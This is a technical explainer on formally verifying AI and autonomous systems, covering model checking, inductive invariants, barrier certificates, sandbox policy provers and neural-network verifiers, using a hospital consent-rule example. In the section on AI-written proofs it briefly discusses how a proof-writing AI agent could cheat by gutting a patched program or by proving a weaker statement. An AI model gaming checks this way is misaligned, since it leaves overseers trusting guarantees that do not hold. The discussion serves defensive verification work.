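If the hospital has ten independent patients, each with their own consent and sending variables, there are $9^{10} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$ combinations. The corrected agent can reach $6^{10}$ of them, or about 60 million, which a program that examines a million states per second can search in about a minute. For twenty patients, the same program would need more than a century.

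If the patients really have nothing to do with one another, it is enough to check one of them. This no longer works once they share something, such as a single connection to the clinic, because what happens to one record can then depend on the others. (Theorem proving can cover any number of patients at once.)

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, ran into this problem with just three options. Their robot chooses between tasks using Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and protecting itself third. The researchers chose these laws for being simple and well known, and don't consider them a workable code of ethics. The robot compares tasks in pairs, for example to see which keeps the human further from danger, and the model checker tried every possible result of these comparisons.

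With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and checking each law took 43 to 52 seconds. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week. They then excluded impossible results, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. This left 1,708,076 states, and each law took 64 to 76 hours to check. In one of their experiments, the real robot had five options to compare. They consider three tasks enough for the proof because the robot's ethical software adds three tasks when a human is heading for danger.

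The check covered only about seven states per second, partly because the tool executes the robot's decision program itself. This is much slower than checking a simplified model of the program, but it rules out mistakes in writing one.

### Symbolic search

A model checker doesn't have to list states one by one. Symbolic search represents a whole set of states by a formula. For one patient and the corrected agent, the reachable states are exactly those that satisfy

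$$(\textit{queued} \rightarrow \neg\textit{none}) \wedge (\textit{sending} \rightarrow \textit{given}).$$

Ten copies of this formula, one per patient, describe all 60,466,176 reachable states of the ten-patient model. The search starts with a formula for the start state and repeatedly computes a formula for all states reachable with one more step. When the formula stops changing, the program tests whether any forbidden state satisfies it.

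Symbolic search gives the same guarantee as listing every state, but it doesn't always save work. If the patients affect one another in complicated ways, the formulas can become about as long as the list they replace.

### Abstraction and refinement

Another remedy is to search a smaller model that leaves out some distinctions. The smaller model must allow every step that the full model allows, but it may also allow extra steps, which can cause false alarms. A standard procedure starts with a very rough model and adds detail only where a false alarm shows it is needed.

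For the corrected hospital agent, the first model might ignore consent and have only three states, *idle*, *queued* and *sending*. Since *sending* could now mean sending without consent, the program reports a possible violation. It then tries to reproduce the violation in the full model and fails, because the agent starts sending only when consent is *given*. The false alarm was caused by leaving consent out of the first model.

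The second model therefore distinguishes *given* from *not given*, but still treats *none* and *withdrawn* as the same. It has 6 states. Of these, 5 are reachable and none is forbidden, so the procedure stops. With ten patients, this abstraction reduces the search from about 60 million states to fewer than 10 million.

If the constraint holds on all trajectories of the smaller model, it also holds on all trajectories of the full model, because every trajectory of the full model has a counterpart in the smaller one. A reported violation may be a false alarm unless the program reproduces it. With infinitely many states, the refinement may never finish.

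The stop-button rule, $\mathbf{AG}(\textit{running} \rightarrow \mathbf{EX}\,\textit{stop})$, requires that whenever the system is running, someone can press stop in the next step. An abstraction can add steps, including a button press that is impossible in the full model, so the smaller model could satisfy the formula even though the full one doesn't.

### Bounded search

Bounded search looks only at trajectories of up to $k$ steps. A program makes a separate copy of the variables for each moment and asks a satisfiability solver for values that make this formula true:

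$$I(s_0) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} (s_i \in B).$$

Here $I(s_0)$ means $s_0$ is the start state, $T(s_i, s_{i+1})$ means the system can step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$, and $B$ is the set of forbidden states. Any solution is a real counterexample in the model.

If there is no solution, the constraint holds for the first $k$ steps and may fail later. The hospital's original, faulty agent passes with $k = 3$ and fails with $k = 4$. A pass covers all trajectories only if $k$ is at least the distance to the farthest reachable state. For the corrected agent that distance is 3, but engineers usually don't know this distance in advance.

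A check can also be bounded because the model itself is small. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to stop language-model agents from taking actions that the current policy forbids. Its main example is software that recommends chemotherapy doses for children. Sharma described the enforcement logic in TLA+, a system specification language, and checked it with TLC, the model checker for TLA+. The constraint requires the system to deny any action invalid under the current policy.

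The model had one agent, five policy versions and three possible actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and referring the case to a person. TLC generated 1,738 states, of which 324 were distinct, and found no violation. The depth of 8 that Sharma reports is the depth of the model's whole state graph, so a deeper search would have found no new states. The check is limited by the number of agents, actions and policy versions chosen for the model.

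The result therefore doesn't cover several agents acting at once, realistic conflicts between policy updates, or a sixth policy version. Sharma acknowledges these gaps and appeals to the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most design errors show up in small models. The hospital's bug fits this hypothesis, since a model with one patient was enough to find it. But a one-patient model could not reveal a bug where the agent sends one patient's record because a different patient consented.

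Sharma's formal model leaves out the language model and lets the agent propose any of the three actions at any time, so the result doesn't depend on the language model behaving well. It does depend on the policy correctly classifying actions as valid or invalid. A dose within the permitted range could still harm a child who is taking another drug, and Sharma notes that the system would let it through. The policy may also be out of date. Sharma estimates that 5,000 agents could take up to 8,194 actions in the 59 seconds before an urgent change takes effect.

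### Why continuous motion is harder

All these searches require a model that is finite or that a program can reduce to a finite one. A clock has infinitely many possible values, but a program can still check the rule that the hospital must answer a withdrawal within 72 hours. All clocks run at the same speed and the rule only compares them with fixed numbers, so the program can group their values into finitely many regions and search those.

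A moving robot is harder to check. Engineers can describe it by a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, such as *approach* and *brake*. In each mode, equations determine how quantities such as distance and speed change, and conditions determine when the robot switches mode. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) explains that a model checker has to calculate the range of values possible in each mode. It may have to repeat the calculation every time the system re-enters the mode, because the starting values can differ.

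No algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it reaches a forbidden state, because a real-valued variable can store an unlimited amount of information. For example, a variable can represent the whole number $n$ as $1/2^n$. Halving the variable adds one to $n$, doubling it subtracts one, and comparing it with 1 tests whether $n$ is zero. Two such counters and a finite set of modes can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that could decide whether any given hybrid automaton reaches a forbidden state could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

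Care robots are not built to imitate arbitrary programs, and many particular hybrid systems can be checked. Tools can also search a range of values larger than the true one, but this produces false alarms. Dennis and colleagues point out that these methods scale badly when the system also makes complicated decisions. They therefore separate the decision-making program from the one that controls movement, and apply model checking only to the decisions.

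This changes what they prove. Instead of $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{bad}$, nothing bad ever happens, they check

$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\textit{bad},$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes". A belief here is an entry in the agent's stored information about the world, and it may be false. The model checker gives the agent every possible combination of incoming information, so the result holds however the world behaves. It doesn't show what the agent's actions do to the world.

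If the patient withdraws consent while a record is queued, the hospital's faulty agent still has consent stored as given. The agent therefore satisfies $\mathbf{G}(\textit{sending} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\textit{given})$ but violates $\mathbf{G}(\textit{sending} \rightarrow \textit{given})$.

### An aircraft that chooses the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe a prototype of ETHAN, a programming language for agents that control unmanned aircraft. A 2016 journal article extended the work. The aircraft normally follows the Rules of the Air. If its ordinary plans fail, the agent requests new ones from a planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it would violate. The concerns are ranked, and the agent prefers plans with fewer and less serious violations.

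In the scenario that they verified, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns violated (higher rank = more serious) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Avoiding collisions with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule (2), avoiding objects on the ground (3), avoiding collisions with aircraft (4) |

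The model checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so that each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues checked one formula for each of the four concerns. Each formula requires roughly that if the chosen plan violates the concern, every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

The four formulas do not quite prove that the agent always makes the best choice. If turning left fails, the remaining options are to return to base or make an emergency landing. Both violate the most serious concern, but the landing also violates two others. An agent that chose the landing would still satisfy all four formulas, because they compare only the worst violation of each plan. Dennis and colleagues note that further formulas of the same kind can prove that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

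The proof also takes the planner's labels as given. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand. If a planner failed to detect people in a field, the agent might land there even though the proof was correct.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists two more ways to check the same aircraft agent. In the first, the model checker uses unnamed plans that may violate any combination of concerns, which tests whether the agent applies the ranking correctly. In the second, it keeps the plans and their consequences fixed and varies only which plans are available. This second check showed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available, which is evidence that the ranking itself leads to the choices people want.

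### A robot that predicts the consequences of its actions

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking on a "consequence engine", a program that simulates each action open to a robot and discards the ethically worse ones. It keeps the actions with the least bad outcomes for humans, then narrows those to the ones with the least bad outcomes for the robot. An earlier version had run on small physical robots, with two playing humans walking towards a hole and another trying to save them. The rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

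Since physical space has infinitely many positions, Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a 5 × 5 grid with the hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reaches its target. They also proved that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen into the hole. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human it needs to reach.

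They also checked the consequence engine without the grid. It had to choose between four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That gives 16 possibilities per action and $16^4 = 65{,}536$ altogether. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the other actions.

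This result is more general than the grid result because it doesn't depend on where anybody stands, but it takes the predictions as given. A simplified world like the grid can badly distort those predictions. A probabilistic model checker calculated that one human in the grid never falls in and the other falls in 72% of the time, which is very different from the results with real robots. In the grid, the robot can reach any square in a single move, and it always begins by going to the far corner.

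Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, start from deontic rules, which specify an autonomous system's obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions. They automatically build a model of the system from these rules and then check temporal-logic queries against the model.

### The house that would not evacuate

An agent can follow its ethical theory correctly and still do something nobody wants. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a smart home that has to respond to a fire at night. The home follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, it forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

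The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because the lights use electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. But at night, people can't see to leave unless the lights are on. Having the lights on, a small bad consequence, was therefore a means to keeping people safe, so the principle ruled out the evacuation.

The program implemented the principle correctly, so checking the implementation would not have revealed the problem. That required a different kind of constraint, such as one Dennis and Fisher tried to verify, that in a fire the house always chooses to evacuate, whatever the time of day or other circumstances. They use the example to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a system's values, since many would have looked at these numbers and missed the consequence.

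The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on, rather than as a means of getting people out. The principle would then not rule out the evacuation on that ground.

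## Theorem proving: deriving the constraint from the system's definition

A model checker could need more than a century to search the hospital model with twenty patients. A proof for any number of patients can fit in about half a page, because it covers what each kind of step does without listing the states, but the hard part is finding the proof.

### Proof by inductive invariant

The hospital's original agent could send a record after the patient had withdrawn consent, and the engineers fixed this by adding a second check of the register. Suppose they instead change the agent so that if a patient withdraws consent while the record is *queued*, the same step sets the agent back to *idle*, with no further check when it sends.

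The constraint is still that the agent is *sending* only while consent is *given*. The obvious proof, by induction, fails. It would have to show that the constraint is true at the start and that no step can make it false. The constraint is true at the start, (none, idle). It is also true at (withdrawn, queued), because the agent isn't sending anything yet. But if the agent sends the record from that state without checking the register, the next state is (withdrawn, sending), which is forbidden.

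The agent is still safe, because every withdrawal empties the queue and so it can never reach (withdrawn, queued). The induction fails because its only hypothesis is that the constraint held one step earlier, and the constraint puts no condition on queued records.

The way out is to prove more than the constraint, by adding that a queued record always has consent:

$$J: \quad (\textit{queued} \rightarrow \textit{given}) \wedge (\textit{sending} \rightarrow \textit{given}).$$

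This is an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. At the start, $J$ is true because the agent is *idle*. The five steps preserve it for these reasons:

| Step | Why $J$ is true afterwards |
|---|---|
| The patient gives consent | Consent is now *given*, so both halves are true |
| The patient withdraws consent | The agent was not *sending*, and the step empties the queue, so the agent is *idle* |
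| The agent queues the record | This is possible only when consent is *given* |
| The agent sends the record | The record was *queued*, so by the first half of $J$ consent was *given*, and sending doesn't change that |
| The agent finishes | The agent is *idle* |

Since $J$ includes the constraint, the constraint holds on all trajectories. $J$ is easier to prove than the constraint alone, even though it is stronger, because the induction step starts from the assumption that $J$ holds in the previous state. The row for sending depends on that assumption.

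In general, for a start state $s_0$, possible steps $T(s, s')$ and forbidden states $B$, the proof has to establish, for all $s$ and $s'$,

$$J(s_0), \qquad J(s) \wedge T(s, s') \rightarrow J(s'), \qquad J(s) \rightarrow s \notin B.$$

The same proof attempt on the original agent fails at withdrawal, which leads from (given, queued) to (withdrawn, queued), a state where $J$ is false. This is the bug that the model checker found. If the agent checks the register again before sending, the constraint is inductive without any addition.

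Nothing in the table depends on how many patients there are. For a whole hospital, the invariant is

$$\forall p: \;\; (\textit{queued}(p) \vee \textit{sending}(p)) \rightarrow \textit{given}(p),$$

where $\forall p$ means "for every patient $p$". Each step changes the variables of one patient. The table covers that patient, and for everyone else nothing has changed. The proof also survives a shared connection to the clinic, which made it impossible for the model checker to look at one patient alone. If the agent has to wait until the connection is free, some steps become impossible and no new ones appear. And the proof would expose an agent that queues one patient's record because a different patient has consented, since the row for queuing needs the consent of the patient whose record it is.

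### What a proof assistant checks

A person can check the table above by eye, but proofs about real software can run to millions of lines. A proof assistant is a program that checks them. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly called Coq) are widely used ones. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof. For the hospital, the statement in Lean could be:

```lean
theorem consent_rule (s : State) (h : Reachable s) (p : Patient) :
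    s.sending p = .sending → s.consent p = .given
```

This means that for any state $s$ the system can reach and any patient $p$, if the agent is sending $p$'s record, then $p$'s consent is given. The proof would follow. A person who trusts Lean can skip it but still needs to read the statement and the definitions behind it, especially the definition of `Reachable`, which contains the five steps.

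A proof assistant's kernel checks whether a proof is valid. Lean's kernel treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an expression, and it checks that the expression has that type, much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return a number returns one. In Isabelle, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel can create, using operations that correspond to rules of logic, such as deriving $B$ from $A$ and $A \rightarrow B$. Only the kernel has to be reliable, and Kleppmann points out that the checker's code is small enough to examine very carefully.

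Automatic solvers need no written proof. Given the hospital's $J$, a solver looks for values that make

$$J(s) \wedge T(s, s') \wedge \neg J(s')$$

true. If none exist, every step preserves $J$. If the engineers had offered the bare constraint as their invariant, the solver would have returned the step from (withdrawn, queued) to (withdrawn, sending). The engineers still have to think of the missing half. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, relies on solvers in this way, and according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often have to supply invariants and other hints when the verifier doesn't succeed alone. Most software developers have never learned how to write them.

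Relying on a solver's answer that "no such values exist" also means trusting a large program full of optimisations. Some solvers can output a proof of that answer for a small checker to confirm, which combines the convenience of a solver with the reliability of a kernel.

### Barrier certificates for continuous motion

Invariants also work for robots, whose positions and speeds change continuously. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the method in 2004. Suppose that the state $x$ of a robot changes at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x)$, that it starts somewhere in the set $X_0$, and that $X_u$ is the set of forbidden states. A barrier certificate is a smooth function $b$ with

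$$b(x) \leq 0 \;\text{ on } X_0, \qquad b(x) > 0 \;\text{ on } X_u, \qquad \nabla b(x) \cdot f(x) \leq 0 \;\text{ for all } x.$$

The last condition means $b$ never increases as the robot moves. Since $b$ starts at or below zero, it can never become positive, so the robot can never enter the forbidden set. The statement $b(x) \leq 0$ plays the same role as $J$ did for the hospital.

For example, a care robot brakes as it approaches a person who is standing still. Its distance from the person is $d$, its speed is $v$, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate $a$, so $\dot{d} = -v$ and $\dot{v} = -a$ until it stops. It must not touch the person while moving, so the forbidden states have $d \leq 0$ and $v > 0$. A suitable certificate is the robot's stopping distance minus the distance it has left:

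$$b(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} - d.$$

$b$ is positive in every forbidden state. While the robot brakes, $b$ changes at the rate $v\dot{v}/a - \dot{d} = -v + v = 0$, and after the robot stops nothing changes. So the robot is safe if $b \leq 0$ when it starts braking. At 1 metre per second, with brakes that slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop. If it is 1.5 metres away, then $b = -0.5$ and it can brake safely.

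This short calculation covers every starting speed and distance with $b \leq 0$ without computing the robot's path. If the person walks towards the robot, $d$ shrinks faster and $b$ can rise, so the engineers need a different certificate with a larger margin. Finding one can be hard. Engineers commonly assume that $b$ is a polynomial and have a program search for its coefficients, but the robot may be safe even if the search fails.

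### What proofs have cost

The standard example of a large proof is seL4, the core of an operating system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification for every input. It took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). That is about 435 lines of code per person-year of verification. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, needed proofs eight times as long as the compiler. Because proofs took so much work, almost nobody verified ordinary software.

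The proofs for 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and its partner Theorem published in October 2026 took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Software compiles a library together with one of its existing fuzz tests into a single program for the RISC-V processor. The compiler adds checks that turn illegal memory access into a crash.
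2. Other software combines this program with a mathematical description of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude comes across a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new statement for the patched program.

The last step would let Claude cheat by changing a program to do nothing, so it can't crash. Anthropic and Theorem discouraged this by penalising patches, giving extra credit for proofs of which inputs a patch affects, and auditing a log of every patch. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq, which nobody needs to review.

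The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor, under a modelled Linux with a fixed amount of memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes. It also covers only what the 239 chosen tests do with the libraries. Within these limits, it rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A test can assert more interesting properties, for example that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, and the guarantee then covers those too.

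The restriction to RISC-V matters because most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe mathematically. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux. Like the RISC-V proofs, this proof is about the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it.

Google DeepMind verified a more ambitious kind of property in November 2026. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced machine-checked proofs of the main cryptographic protections in the messaging service Signal, down to the processor instructions. In the system described in the accompanying paper, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a person guides one AI agent in writing the specification in Lean. A team of other agents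 then searches for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The properties include authentication (each party is talking to the right person), forward secrecy (somebody who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become private again after such a theft). These are much closer to the hospital's concern with privacy than the absence of crashes is, and they show that proofs that take little effort aren't limited to shallow properties.

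The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proofs cover a small command-line program that uses Signal's code to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. They leave out key generation and assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure.

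### Deciding what to prove

When proofs take less work, it becomes worthwhile to verify software that nobody would have devoted twenty person-years to proving correct. People also have to review only the statement being proved instead of the program, which is why Kleppmann would rather use AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one.

In mathematics, stating a theorem is often easier than proving it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on what it means for centuries. There is no comparably short, agreed statement of a hospital's duty of confidentiality, or even of what a software library should do.

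Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that returns a stream of data in pieces. Its reading function should limit each request to the data still left, but it mistakenly uses the total length of the stream. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the library returns 16 bytes from beyond the end, which could belong to anyone. The library's fuzz test reads only once, so the statement that the test never crashes is true for every input and its proof is correct, even though the library has a serious bug.

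They examined 29 of the libraries that Claude had verified and found that the fuzz tests used 22.1% of the available functions on average. They then had AI agents write broader tests, which call the functions in every order that the documentation permits and use 89.3% of them on average. For reading from a stream, one of the ordering rules is

$$(\neg\textit{read} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{open}) \wedge \mathbf{G}\big(\textit{close} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\neg\textit{read} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{open})\big),$$

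where $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next state". There must be no reading until the stream is open, and the same ban starts again after every closing. The hospital's faulty formula $\neg\textit{sending} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{given}$ lacked this second half.

Nobody has yet proved that the libraries pass the broader tests. Such a proof can't follow one fixed sequence of calls, so it needs an invariant that holds in every situation a well-behaved user of the library can bring about. In the example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, and the buggy function breaks it. Lim and colleagues released the tests as open challenges and also found new bugs by running them as ordinary tests.

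Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells formal verification, distinguish two ways a correct proof can be about the wrong thing. One is that the formal model differs from the code. Suppose a language model translates the hospital's software into Lean and leaves out the step in which a patient withdraws consent. The original, faulty agent then satisfies the constraint in the model, and Lean accepts the proof. They cite a real case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook description of the algorithm Etcd is based on, which had little to do with Etcd's own code. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real software.

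The statement can also differ from what people meant. In one example, researchers gave a translation program the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The program wrote it in Lean with $x$ as a natural number. No natural number satisfies the condition $3^x = 5$, so the false claim becomes provable. Similarly, if an error in the definition of `Reachable` means that no state counts as reachable, the hospital's theorem is true of any agent.

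Rewarding an AI agent for finished proofs gives it an incentive to make mistakes of this kind, since a weaker statement is easier to prove. One useful check is whether the specification excludes known faults. Google DeepMind's researchers put two old bugs back into Signal's code, and the system proved that each violated the specification. The hospital can run the same check on its original agent. If that agent also passes, the statement or the formal model is wrong. This check doesn't reveal rules that everyone forgot to specify.

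### Proofs about what an agent is permitted to do

None of these proofs covers an agent that contains a large neural network, whose behaviour is much harder to describe in a few rules. An alternative is to prove something about the agent's permissions instead. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs AI agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments. A supervisor program outside the agent's reach checks outgoing requests against a policy. The supervisor can let the agent read data through an interface but not write through it, and it keeps the real passwords away from the agent. OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to verify what a policy permits.

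A typical question for a policy prover is whether everything that a policy allows lies within some limit. Suppose the hospital wants its agent to write only to two partner clinics, *clinic-north* and *clinic-south*. An administrator has written a policy that allows reading from any hospital system and writing to any address that begins with "clinic". If $P(r)$ means that the policy allows the request $r$, and $Q(r)$ means that $r$ stays within the limit, the policy is acceptable if $P(r) \rightarrow Q(r)$ for every $r$. A solver therefore looks for a request with

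$$P(r) \wedge \neg Q(r).$$

Reading is within the limit, so only writing can violate it. The solver searches for an address that begins with "clinic" but is neither *clinic-north* nor *clinic-south*, and it might return *clinic-x*. This is a real vulnerability, because an outsider may be able to register such an address. The administrator replaces the prefix rule with the two names, and the solver now searches for an address that is one of the two but also neither of them. None exists, so the new policy stays within the limit for every possible request.

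This proof needs no invariant, because the policy judges each request independently of earlier ones. A solver can often complete it in well under a second. The result holds whatever the agent does, even if somebody has manipulated it, as long as every request passes through the supervisor. But the agent can still do a lot of harm within its permissions. For example, the corrected policy allows it to send the wrong patient's record to *clinic-north*. To express the consent rule, the policy would need each request to include the patient's current consent.

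Amazon has used the same idea to check who can access customers' data in its cloud. Its tool Zelkova, which Amazon researchers described in 2018, translates access policies into formulas and uses solvers to compare them. By 2022, Amazon was making about a billion solver calls a day. It could grow so large partly because customers don't have to write specifications. Amazon supplies general questions that almost everyone wants answered, such as whether a policy gives access to the public. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon released in 2023, adds proofs about the language itself, for example that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. Permissions are thus a part of AI governance where the specification is relatively easy to get right, while standard questions of this kind are harder to find for fairness or human dignity.

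### Combining local proofs

A single proof about all the parts of a hospital's system would be long and would have to change whenever any part changed. In a compositional proof, we instead prove a property of each part and then show that these properties together imply the constraint.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) gives a theorem of this kind, checked in Lean. Each component has an invariant and a law that defines which changes it may make, and it votes on every proposed joint step. A component is "faithful" if it votes only for changes that obey its law and preserve its invariant, and if the changes it makes alone also preserve the invariant. A joint step happens only if every component involved votes for it and the step satisfies the conditions of a "parent clock", which coordinates the components. Under the theorem, if the components and clocks all meet their local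 obligations, the whole system takes only steps that the overall specification permits. A group of components with its clock counts as a component itself, so the argument can be repeated for any number of levels. Gopinath applies it to teams of AI agents working under supervision.

The hospital model can be divided into a register, which stores consent, and the agent, which holds the queue. The agent blocks withdrawals while it is sending, which encodes the model's assumption that patients can't withdraw at that moment. The parent clock allows a withdrawal only if the agent empties its queue in the same step, and allows queuing only if the register shows consent. Together, these local rules imply the invariant from the beginning of the section.

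The joint step is important because, in real hospital software, the register might record the withdrawal first and then send the agent a message to empty its queue. Until the message arrives, the system is in the state (withdrawn, queued), and the agent can send the record. The invariant fails even though each part does its own job correctly. Gopinath says that using the theorem in practice requires a further proof that the distributed software and its effects on the outside world correspond to the formal model.

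Local proofs of safety properties can rely on one another without being circular. The proof for each part assumes only that the others have met their obligations up to the previous step, so the properties hold at every step by induction. This doesn't work for liveness properties. Suppose the agent will eventually send the record if the clinic eventually identifies itself, and the clinic will eventually identify itself if the agent eventually sends the record. Both can wait forever without breaking either rule, so one of them needs an obligation to act first.

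Gopinath also asks for a lower limit on behaviour as well as an upper one:

$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max}.$$

Here $L_{\text{system}}$ is the set of behaviours the system can produce, $L_{\max}$ contains those it is permitted to produce, and $L_{\min}$ contains those it must be able to produce. An agent that refuses every task satisfies the upper limit, $L_{\max}$, and only the lower limit, $L_{\min}$, excludes it. The theorem about local obligations gives only the upper limit, so designers have to prove separately that the system can do each useful thing they require.

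### When nobody finds a proof

A failed proof doesn't show that the constraint is false. The first attempt in this section failed on a safe agent, at the step from (withdrawn, queued) to (withdrawn, sending). The same attempt fails at the same step on the hospital's original agent, which is unsafe because it can reach (withdrawn, queued) in three steps. The safe agent, which empties its queue, never reaches that state. Engineers can therefore investigate a failed step by checking whether its starting state is reachable. If it is, they have found a bug. If it isn't, the reason is often the missing part of the invariant.

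A model checker can in principle determine whether a finite model satisfies a constraint. But no program can find a proof or a counterexample for every system with unlimited memory, for the same reason that no program can decide whether any given program eventually stops. A constraint on such a system may therefore be true even though every attempt to prove it fails.

It is also hard to learn much from a language model's failure to prove a specification. Anthropic's published material includes specifications that Claude could not prove, and each may be false, true but difficult to prove, or provable by a later model. A proof that a violation is possible does settle the matter, as with the two old bugs in Signal's code. People who need an answer about a particular system should therefore look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time.

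## Proofs about the neural network itself

A policy prover shows what an agent is permitted to do, whatever network the agent contains. Because a neural network is a precisely defined mathematical function, programs called network verifiers can also prove properties of the network directly. They have mostly been used on networks far smaller than a language model.

### What a network verifier takes in

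A network verifier needs the network's weights (the numbers set by training), an input region $X$ and an output condition $Y$. The question is whether every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition:

$$\forall x \in X: \;\; f(x) \in Y.$$

The verifier answers "proved", returns an input that violates the condition, or gives up.

For example, suppose the hospital uses a tiny network to sound an alarm when a patient's temperature is abnormal. Its input $x$ is the temperature minus 37 °C, and it has two neurons:

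$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The function $\max(0, z)$, called a ReLU, is common in neural networks. $h_1$ responds to fever and $h_2$ to low temperature, and the alarm sounds if $y$ exceeds 1.5. The hospital wants no alarm while the temperature is within one degree of 37 °C, so the input region is $-1 \leq x \leq 1$ and the output condition is $y \leq 1.5$. The condition holds because $y$ is the size of the deviation, which can't exceed 1 in this region, but nobody could see this at a glance in a network with thousands of neurons.

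### Splitting into cases

A ReLU neuron is either active, when it passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, when it returns 0. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear function, and a standard solver can check the output condition. For the alarm, if $x \geq 0$ then $y = x$, and if $x \leq 0$ then $y = -x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, so the condition holds.

With $n$ neurons there can be $2^n$ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, which gives about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. To avoid checking them all, their solver looks for a counterexample while temporarily allowing neurons to break the ReLU rule. It corrects these neurons one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when the corrections don't settle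 whether a counterexample exists. Many neurons never need splitting. Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

### Pushing bounds through the layers

The other main method calculates the range of values that each neuron can take, one layer after another. For the alarm:

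| Quantity | Calculated range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| $h_1$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $y = h_1 + h_2$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

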